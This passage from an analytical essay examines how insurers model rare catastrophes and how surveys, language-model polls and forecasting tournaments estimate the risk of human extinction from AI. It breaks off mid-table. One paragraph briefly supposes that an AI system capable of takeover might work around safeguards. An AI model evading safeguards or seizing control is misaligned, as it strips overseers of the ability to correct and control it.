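Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, whereas American insurers in the 1980s had records of many hurricanes but very few of the kind that could ruin them. The official record held about 150 hurricanes that had struck the United States since 1900, many of them when far fewer people lived on the coast. An insurer who averaged past claims could set premiums for an ordinary year and still have little idea what a direct hit on Miami would cost.

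### Simulating storms that never happened

In 1986 Karen Clark, a former research engineer at an insurance company, proposed a way around the shortage of storm records. As Gray (2021) describes in *Hazardous simulations*, a study based on interviews with modellers, insurers and regulators, Clark took features of recorded storms, such as central pressure, forward speed and track, and used a computer to recombine them at random into tens of thousands of storms that had never happened but plausibly could.

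A catastrophe model is a simulation of this kind, which Johnson (2011), in *Insuring climate change?*, divides into three modules. The hazard module generates storms and their wind speeds. The vulnerability module estimates how much damage those winds do to buildings. The financial module calculates what the insurer owes for that damage under its policies. Gray, in *Damage Functions*, describes running synthetic hurricanes thousands of times into "a computer-copy of a coastal community".

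Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and at most one of three possible storms hits them in any year.

| Storm | Chance per year | Houses hit | Share of value destroyed | Insurer's loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 400 | 10% | 8 million dollars | 6.2% |
| B | 1% | 600 | 30% | 36 million dollars | 1.2% |
| C | 0.2% | 1,000 | 60% | 120 million dollars | 0.2% |

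Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives the average annual loss, in millions of dollars:

0.05 × 8 + 0.01 × 36 + 0.002 × 120 = 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.24 = 1.

That is 1,000 dollars a house. The last column of the table matters just as much to the insurer, because plotting it for thousands of storms gives the exceedance probability curve, a falling line that shows how much capital to hold. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) gives the standard rule, which is to hold the smallest sum that losses will exceed with no more than a chosen probability. If the insurer chooses 0.4 per cent, or one year in 250, it needs 36 million dollars in this example, because only storm C costs more.

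The price depends heavily on the chance of storm C, about which the insurer knows least. If the modeller puts that chance at 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.2, the average annual loss rises only to 1.36 million dollars, but the capital the insurer needs rises from 36 million to 120 million. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that capital at risk, the price of covering one house rises from 2,800 dollars to 7,360. The insurer can't tell from 120 years of records which estimate is right, because they have a 79 per cent chance of containing no such storm if the annual chance is 0.2 per cent, and a 55 per cent chance if it is 0.5 per cent.

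Bradley cites growing evidence that insurers, and particularly reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), add an "ambiguity premium" when they distrust the probabilities. A very cautious company could go further and hold enough capital to satisfy every credible model. In the example, that means 120 million dollars if even one credible model gives storm C a probability of 0.5 per cent. But somebody then has to decide which models are credible, and there are many for hurricanes. A Florida state commission used 972 in a 2007 assessment.

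### After Hurricane Andrew

Insurers at first saw little need for this. They assumed, based on Hurricane Hugo in 1989, that a catastrophe in Florida would cost them at most about $4 billion. Hurricane Andrew cost them about four times as much in August 1992. Eleven insurers went bankrupt, leaving some 16,000 homeowners with $465 million in unpaid claims, which the state eventually had to cover. Earthquakes in Los Angeles in 1994 and Kobe, Japan, in 1995 added to insurers' alarm.

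Clark's company had estimated 13 billion dollars of damage before Andrew reached land, and the accuracy of that figure established the models' reputation. But the storm was already on its way, so the estimate tested the models' vulnerability module and gave no evidence about how often such storms occur.

The models spread anyway, partly because they settled a dispute over insurers' sharp price increases after each disaster. According to Gray, consumer groups helped persuade regulators to accept the models because a price based on thousands of simulated years would already account for the next hurricane, and so should not change right after it hit. Regulators allowed higher premiums on that understanding. Reinsurers became more willing to cover Florida because they now had an agreed figure for the probable maximum loss.

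The models also helped investors outside the insurance business take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds. In the example, an insurer with 36 million dollars of capital could raise the other 84 million by issuing such a bond. Investors pay the money at the start to a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets and pays them interest plus an extra sum from the insurer. The insurer takes the 84 million if storm C strikes; otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. If the model is right, their expected loss each year is 0.2 per cent of 84 million, or 168,000 dollars. Bondholders pay before the storm, whereas American reactor owners would pay most of their share in instalments after an accident. Investors are willing to pay in advance partly because a hurricane has little effect on their other investments.

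Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, saw these schemes as combining the fear that catastrophes were becoming uninsurable with "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity". He doubted neither, and asked how long the networks of insurers and investors could hold together. In a comment on the article, O'Malley wanted scholars to study how people already govern catastrophe risks. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, use this remark against Beck. The bonds support O'Malley on who can pay, because they bring in more money, but they do not make the chance of storm C any better known.

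### Terrorism after September 2001

American insurers had covered terrorism for seven decades under "all perils" policies, which pay for damage from any cause they do not exclude. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) offers a behavioural explanation for this reversal. An official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that insurers and reinsurers had "determined that terrorism is not an insurable risk at this time".

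Insurers covered terrorism in August 2001, but by October many wanted to stop. By Beck's insurance test, terrorism had just become incalculable, though insurers can hardly have known less about it than they did in August. They had suffered an enormous loss, and the reinsurers who bore most of it were reluctant to risk another. Their refusal is good evidence of how they had come to see the danger and how much capital they were prepared to lose.

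Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Kunreuther (2004) explains in *Policy watch* that the Act makes the federal government and insurers share commercial losses of up to 100 billion dollars. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of a large loss, and the government then pays most of the rest. Neither has to pay for losses above the ceiling, much like the cap on nuclear liability. Congress wrote that the industry would meanwhile develop "a viable financial services market for private terrorism risk insurance". The Act was originally due to expire after three years, but Congress has kept renewing it, and the 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027.

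In September 2002, before the Act passed, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that had begun by modelling earthquakes, launched a model of terrorist attacks in the United States. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that RMS's advisers included terrorism researchers from the University of St Andrews and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and that RMS had also used an expert elicitation with senior American officials. Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting probabilities from specialists when records are missing or sparse. In one form, the Delphi method, which RAND pioneered in the 1950s, experts give their judgements, compare them with the group's and revise them over several rounds. An early use was to estimate which American cities the Soviet Union was most likely to bomb.

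The model eventually covered 35 types of attack, from ordinary explosives to nuclear weapons, and RMS presents the losses as exceedance probabilities. An insurer can therefore read a terrorism curve the same way as a hurricane curve, even though the terrorism curve draws on officials' opinions rather than a century of storm records.

RMS has since added a great deal of data, and in *Will a Clearer Picture Emerge for Terrorism Insurers?* (2017) it counted more than 140,000 past attacks in its catalogue. Those records help with estimating the risk of car bombs and shootings, but hardly help with a terrorist nuclear explosion, which has never happened. An RMS specialist told PropertyCasualty360 (2013) that terrorism can be priced because it can be modelled, and that a number of insurers were covering it at a profit. RMS has an interest in saying so because it sells the model, and the profits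 are weak evidence that the premiums were high enough. Even if a very large attack came once in 30 years on average, an insurer would have about a two in three chance of seeing none between 2001 and 2013, and almost any premium would then have looked sufficient.

Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, also react to precautions. An attacker may pick another target when police guard the first, so an expert's estimate of the probability of an attack on a particular building can go out of date as soon as somebody acts on it.

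Investors were more cautious than the curves suggested. In a paper for Congress, Gordon Woo of RMS wrote that capital had returned after the disasters of 1992 and 1994, but investors were still reluctant to cover terrorism in the United States. Nobody had yet issued a catastrophe bond for it. Woo cited the much shorter historical record as a reason. Another likely reason is that a very large attack could also lower share prices, so a bondholder might lose money on bonds and shares at the same time.

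### What people learn by imagining an attack

In *Enacting catastrophe*, the anthropologist Stephen Collier (2008) argues that such modelling is a distinct and coherent form of knowledge, which he calls enactment. He disagrees with critics who dismiss it as guesswork or as merely subjective. An actuary looks for regularities in an archive of past events, while someone who enacts a catastrophe imagines an event and works out its consequences from an inventory of what it could damage. Collier traces the practice from American civil defence planners in the late 1940s, who studied a possible nuclear attack, through the natural hazard models of the 1960s and 1970s, to terrorism risk assessment and proposals to use it to distribute federal money.

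He is persuasive about the damage. Engineers can test how a roof fails in high wind and correct the vulnerability module after each storm. But working out what an attack would do doesn't show how often attacks will come. The hurricane modellers took their frequencies from records of past storms, so their models combine both of Collier's forms of knowledge, as Gray points out. The terrorism modellers had much poorer records of the worst attacks and relied on experts to fill the gap.

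Officials who only want to rehearse their response to a disaster don't need to estimate how often it will happen. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that this kind of preparedness becomes prominent when threats reach the limits of insurance. In Britain the law requires emergency services to hold regular exercises. In one series, Project Argus, counterterrorism advisers begin by telling their audience that the next attack is a question of when, not if. They show a film of a bomb going off in a shopping centre or hotel, and the audience has to decide what to do next. *The myth of preparedness*, a critical essay on these exercises, objects that they promise to prepare people for the unexpected but drill them in fixed routines. That is a fair criticism of the promise, but a manager who has practised getting people out of a building is still better prepared than one who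 hasn't.

According to Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, whom Aradau and van Munster quote, an insurer may cover a risk despite scientific uncertainty if it expects an acceptable loss ratio, the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims. What counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on each company's finances. This helps to explain why insurers could cover terrorism again before anyone had learned to predict it. But in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle found that insurers' changing judgements also cause crises in the supply of cover and shut some people out.

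Beck eventually said something similar. Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen (2021), in *Climate change and insurance*, report that in 2009 he accepted that private companies may insure catastrophes, but expected such cover to be "selective" and "fragile". His example was terrorism insurance, which he said private insurers offered only once the government backed them. This claim is much weaker than his original one, and it fits the American experience well.

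Aradau and van Munster, who study security politics, examine responses to terrorism beyond insurance, in policing, detention and war. They argue that people came to see terrorism as unpredictable and unlimited in the harm it could do, and that governments responded with precaution. Officials treated any level of risk as unacceptable, reasoned from the worst case and moved the burden of proof on to suspects. Britain held terrorism suspects indefinitely in Belmarsh prison, sometimes on evidence such as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. Tony Blair defended the invasion of Iraq by asking how forgiving people would be if he had failed to act and the intelligence had turned out to be right. Aradau and van Munster found that uncontrollable risks favoured quick decisions by the executive, with less scrutiny from the courts, rather than the increase in democratic debate that Beck had hoped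 for.

Of these accounts, Aradau and van Munster's best explains how governments act forcefully on a danger without estimating its probability. It does not help in judging whether the danger justified the action, and they say that what counts for their approach is "not whether terrorism can be controlled". The sociologist Frank Furedi objects to officials reasoning from what is possible instead of what is probable. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* argues that they end up dramatising uncertainty. Even a rough probability would have let critics ask whether a chance of 1 in 100, or of 1 in a million, was enough to hold someone without trial.

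### Hurricanes in a changing climate

Climate change creates a different problem for insurers by making past records a less reliable guide. Johnson used Atlantic hurricanes to test what she calls the "uninsurability hypothesis", the idea that climate change belongs to a class of risks that nobody can calculate or insure. After more than forty interviews, she found that most insurers and reinsurers were not yet accounting for climate change in their everyday pricing. Many said they could adjust prices and policies each year as the effects appeared. Occasional disasters even helped sustain the reinsurance business, because prices rise after heavy losses. In the catastrophe bond market, Johnson saw investors choosing places whose risks they could profit from, and little sign of insurers fleeing uninsurable places.

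The hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers 80 billion dollars but did not cause a string of bankruptcies like the one in 1992, so the models had apparently helped. But they had underestimated losses by 30 to 60 per cent in some coastal counties, partly because the data on buildings were poor. RMS decided that the long-run average no longer described the near future. It brought in a small group of climate experts to weigh 13 factors that drive hurricanes, such as sea temperatures and wind patterns, and combined their judgements into a forecast for 2006 to 2010. The new model raised the estimated risk on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts by 21 to 40 per cent.

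Elicitation had caused little trouble in terrorism insurance, which businesses buy, but it caused more in home insurance. Consumer groups accused RMS of colluding with insurers and said that the industry had broken its promise of stable, long-term prices. RMS withdrew the model from Florida's review in 2007, and South Carolina later banned the use of such forecasts in setting home insurance rates. No major hurricane struck the United States from 2006 to 2010. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared the skill of such forecasts to that of a room full of monkeys. He had served as an expert in a later elicitation.

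The quiet years are only weak evidence against the RMS forecast. About 100 major hurricanes have struck the United States since 1851, or roughly 0.6 a year. At that rate, the chance of none in five years is about 5 per cent. If the RMS forecast meant a rate 30 per cent higher, the chance was about 2 per cent. Five years without a major hurricane was unlikely at either rate, and it favoured the old average by only about 2.5 to 1.

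Some insurers still retreated from the coast. Reinsurers and credit-rating agencies, which were outside state insurance regulators' control, adopted the five-year view, and the agencies concluded that insurers in the southern Atlantic states were $82 billion short of the capital they needed. Florida's politicians refused to let premiums rise to match. Many companies cut their coverage, and Citizens, the state-run insurer of last resort, became the largest home insurer in Florida. The companies that left had estimated the probability of losses, but they could not charge what they thought the risk was worth because it was more than voters wanted to pay.

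According to Gray, the large price increases that many people feared had not happened by 2017, because there was a lull in storms and investors supplied new money. So far this supports Johnson against the strong version of the hypothesis, but the evidence is limited because insurers faced few storms during the lull. Modellers think a direct hit on Miami by a Category 5 hurricane could cost insurers $180 billion, more than twice their losses from 2004 and 2005 combined.

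### A disaster that leaves no insurer

Some AI disasters would resemble those insurers already model. If a faulty or hostile system shut down hospitals and power stations across a country, the victims would still have policies and most insurers would still exist. A modeller could simulate the failure across an inventory of businesses, as RMS does with terrorist attacks. Some people have also proposed catastrophe bonds for AI.

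Most of the model is unnecessary for extinction. Everybody is exposed and the damage is total, so there is nothing for the vulnerability module to estimate. Analysts still need the probability of extinction, which a simulation of the consequences can't supply. They have no earlier cases whose features a computer could recombine, as Clark did with storms. They can imagine how a takeover by AI systems might unfold, and may learn from this which safeguards would matter, but someone must then judge how likely each step is. Like terrorism modellers, they also face an opponent who reacts, since a system capable of a takeover might work around the safeguards.

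Insurers' ways of spreading losses would also fail for extinction. A reinsurer can use much of the same capital to back policies against Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, because the two seldom happen in the same year. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance in a given year and they occur independently, the chance of both is 1 in 250,000. Extinction would hit every region and every line of business at once. The price of a bond that investors forfeited only at extinction would be no better a measure of the risk than the eclipse bet of 1999 was.

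Insurers can use a hurricane model of doubtful accuracy because they reprice their policies every year and soon see more storms. The RMS experts had a long record to argue over, and their forecast covered only five years, after which anyone could compare it with what had happened. People who study AI can check forecasts of smaller accidents in this way, but they will never be able to correct a 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk against repeated outcomes, so they have to rely much more heavily on expert judgement.

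## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction

People who want expert judgement on extinction from AI have usually sent out questionnaires, whereas RMS had a small group of climate experts weigh named factors against a long record of storms. In October 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an American research group, led the best-known of these surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the answers of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal the following year.

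*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, notes that the headlines about the survey all made much the same claim, that researchers see a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Other writers cite 14.4 or 16.2 per cent from the same survey. All three figures are in the results, but they come from different questions, none of which was about extinction alone.

### Who answered, and what they read

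Grace's team searched for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, 15 per cent of whom took part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. The team also offered 50 dollars, because a pilot had shown that payment increased responses.

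The team gave each participant a random selection of questions to keep the questionnaire short. Some critics concluded from the small number of answers to each extinction question that most participants had skipped the subject. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that at least 95 per cent answered some version of each type of question.

Nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for the worst outcome.

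Each person also received one of three more direct questions. The basic version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause this outcome. The third added a time limit of 100 years to the basic version.

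| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

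The mean is 16.2 per cent for the basic version of the question and 14.4 per cent for the version with a time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the second figure as a mean "extinction risk within 100 years", which keeps the time limit but leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered. Disempowered people might go on living, permanently without control of their affairs. Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, since several participants wrote comments about other outcomes.

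The answers also break a rule of probability. Every catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the first kind can't be more likely than the second. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a higher mean, 19.4 per cent against 16.2, and a median twice as high. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than 1 per cent of the time. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

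The same participants gave a lower estimate when they had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes. They gave the extremely bad outcome only 9 per cent on average, although it includes extinction and the question assumed that the powerful machines would exist. Perhaps the other four outcomes reminded them of what else could happen, or perhaps some participants consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The gap between 14.4 and 16.2 per cent is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that 1.8 points of the risk lie more than a century away.

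Wording mattered even more when Grace's team asked about dates. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues count such results as evidence that the forecasts are not accurate.

### Why the mean is three times the median

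Suppose ten researchers answer the basic question with these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80.

The median, halfway along the list, is 5 per cent. The numbers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 per cent. These answers are invented, but their median and mean almost exactly match those of the real survey. The mean is much higher than the median because two of the ten people account for 120 of the 163 points. If the most worried person changed her answer from 80 to 20 per cent, the mean would fall to 10.3 per cent and the median would stay the same.

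The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better suited to someone who has to make a decision and has no reason to trust one of the ten more than another, because picking an adviser at random and adopting that adviser's probability gives a 16.3 per cent chance of catastrophe overall. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team used for its control rods, would be zero here because a single answer of 0 makes the whole product zero.

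Most people also tend to round percentages to numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 50, and a person who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 has no obvious number to write down. Some critics suspect that people who answer "5 per cent" often mean something far smaller. In one experiment, college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the researchers changed the format and supplied examples of rare events. Grace replies that anyone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that the many people who answer 10 per cent or more are unlikely to all mean "almost never".

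That defends the high answers well, but the median does not depend on how high they are. If everyone in the invented group who answered below 10 per cent really meant zero, the mean would fall only from 16.3 to 15, while the median would fall from 5 to 0. The real survey's median has the same weakness, because 53 per cent of those who answered the basic question gave less than 10 per cent. The 5 per cent reported in headlines looks cautious, but it is therefore the figure most exposed to this objection.

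Rounding may also help explain why the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. When most answers are one of a few round numbers, opinion can shift considerably before the median moves from 5 to 10. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, even as the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier.

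Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But the 2023 answers are still the usual benchmark, and two studies from 2026 use them.

With 1,321 answers that vary as widely as these, the usual margin of error for the mean is about 1.2 percentage points either way. That margin describes how closely the answers represent the opinions of researchers like those who replied, not how close those opinions are to the truth. A million answers would shrink the margin almost to nothing, but the survey would still measure only opinion, because it would include no observed cases of extinction.

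Averaging opinions can still help when people's errors cancel out, as they did for the Lloyd's underwriters Knight described. Grace and colleagues make this case cautiously, adding that AI researchers know the technology well but have no special skill at forecasting. Errors don't cancel when people err in the same direction, and the effects of question wording suggest that many researchers do.

### Selection

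Of the researchers who answered the basic question, 47 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. But 85 per cent of those contacted did not reply, so the share among all of them could in principle be anywhere from 7 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have gone that high, to 92 per cent, if all of them would have.

Grace has evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that AI safety campaigners answered the survey and everyone else ignored it. Only about one participant in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 per cent. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate. Women also replied less often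 and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those contacted.

These surveys can't show whether people who publish on AI are the right people to ask. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. A student who thought AI would probably end in disaster might well have chosen another career.

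In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many skilled AI researchers had encountered few of the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. Field takes this to mean that lack of knowledge lowers people's estimates. It may, but people who already find the danger plausible also have more reason to read about it, which could equally explain the pattern. The 2023 survey supports Field's interpretation only modestly. Participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities, but the median among those who had barely considered it was no lower than the overall median.

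In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and about whether people could recover from a failure, the question behind Bostrom's point about trial and error. A researcher's survey answer of "5 per cent" reflects some position on both questions, but readers can't infer that position from the number.

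### Other people, other questions

Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included open-ended questions about their concerns. Reportedly only 3 per cent brought up existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 5 per cent in Grace's survey, because someone can assign extinction a 5 per cent chance and still mention misinformation first. In 2023, 86 per cent of those asked thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern. Asking about extinction directly also makes people consider a risk they might never have raised themselves.

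AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its 4 per cent response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has a competing survey to defend, but a 4 per cent response rate does leave even more room for selection bias than a 15 per cent one.

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34, with answers from 5 to 95. High estimates were to be expected, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom become leaders in preventing it. The question did not mention AI and also covered nuclear war and engineered viruses, so the median is not a p(doom) for AI alone. One participant wrote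 that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Two older surveys of people who study AI risk show how far results can differ even within one small field. In one, 44 people gave a median probability of 30 per cent that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their users intended. In the other, 75 people gave a median of 10 per cent for a broader range of AI catastrophes, including deliberate misuse, although the broader range should have led to a higher figure.

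The first survey had a larger share of staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for its pessimism. MIRI staff gave an average estimate of 80 per cent, while participants from other named organisations averaged 28 per cent. The second survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90 per cent. Such a list can anchor answers, because people take the options as a hint about which answers are normal.

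MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard University in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 members of the audience before and after the talk for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They adapted Grace's basic question and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent.

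The first figure is about three times the researchers' mean, but the audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and they answered on the assumption that nobody would step in to slow the companies down. They also had to choose one of seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5 per cent". Kestin and Soares counted every answer in that range as 2.5 per cent, whether the person thought the chance was one in a million or 4 per cent.

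The change in answers during the evening is more informative. Nine of the fifteen people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The danger from AI did not change during the event, so the new answers reflect the arguments people had heard, and perhaps some pressure to agree with the speaker. Researchers who answered Grace's survey in 2023, after months of public warnings about AI, may have been open to similar influences.

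Researchers' probability estimates also reveal little about what they want done. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and a slightly larger share chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Support for slowing down may have grown in those three years, but the surveys asked different questions, which could explain part of the difference.

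### What 241 language models answered

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put Grace's basic question, word for word, to language models from 33 developers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the answers of 241 models, averaging each model's answers over five attempts. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas the middle nine-tenths of the human researchers' estimates had ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause given in 88 per cent of the models' answers.

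Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from much the same text, including articles about Grace's survey, and almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence than similar answers from 241 people who had reached them separately.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* equally reliable sources is only as good as averaging

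*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 241 / 121, or about two. With a correlation of 0.9 it is barely more than one. Nobody can measure the correlation for this question, because nobody knows the right answer, but the arithmetic shows how little a large number of models may add, as with the backup diesels in a flood.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. The typical estimate rose from 7 per cent for the cheapest models to about 13 per cent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess hardly changed, but the top of their plausible range rose. Perhaps more capable models assess the danger better. They may also have absorbed more writing by people worried about AI, or their developers may have trained them differently. These possibilities cannot be distinguished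 using Kauk's data. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

Kauk suggests testing whether the figure persists when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. Until someone does that, a person who asks several chatbots for a second opinion may wrongly believe that human experts agree. If AI researchers consult the same chatbots before answering the next survey, their answers will also become less independent.

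## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get better estimates of extinction risk than surveys provide. Researchers who answer a survey give a number once and face no penalty if it is careless. The tournament rewarded participants for spending months on the question and arguing with those who disagreed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, was one of the organisers.

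The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related fields. The 172 questions ranged from the price of green hydrogen in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the final stage, they read another team's arguments. Each team wrote up its reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

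The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more inclined to believe in extinction. That is plausible but untested, since the participants took no personality test.

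### Rewarding honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain tomorrow has a 70 per cent chance. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better. Her expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70 per cent,

0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 if she reports 100 per cent.

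Any report other than 70 per cent gives her an expected score worse than 0.21, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the difference itself rather than its square, her average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100 per cent, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

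A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if the organiser pays people according to their scores. Witkowski (2021) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real competitions give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters. A forecaster in a large field may then do better with an extreme forecast, which will probably lower her score but could put her first.

Even with careful payments, the method doesn't work for extinction, and neither does betting. No organiser can pay people in 2100 for forecasts they made in 2022. The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.38 per cent but reports 3 per cent worsens her expected Brier score by less than 0.001, compared with 0.09 for the exaggeration about rain.

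For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). In the original method, organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Organisers can calculate the scores as soon as both groups have answered. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, tournament participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their scores depended on how accurate those predictions about other people were.

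Karger and Monrad's paper uses an example to explain how predicting other people's opinions could lead forecasters to the truth. Three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. The flaw is that they could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too.

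The argument assumes that people who do serious work on a question expect that work to lead everyone to the same answer. On AI, two groups worked for months and still finished far apart, so a participant had to predict how each group tended to think as well as where the evidence pointed. The paper also warns that a forecaster might ignore something she knew because others would not know it. It proposes large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

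Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored by a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because nobody can check whether the people whose forecasts are being predicted are accurate over that period. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they have been shown to work against real outcomes.

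### Four months of argument

The tournament counted AI as having caused extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. It also asked about a lesser catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers follow.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
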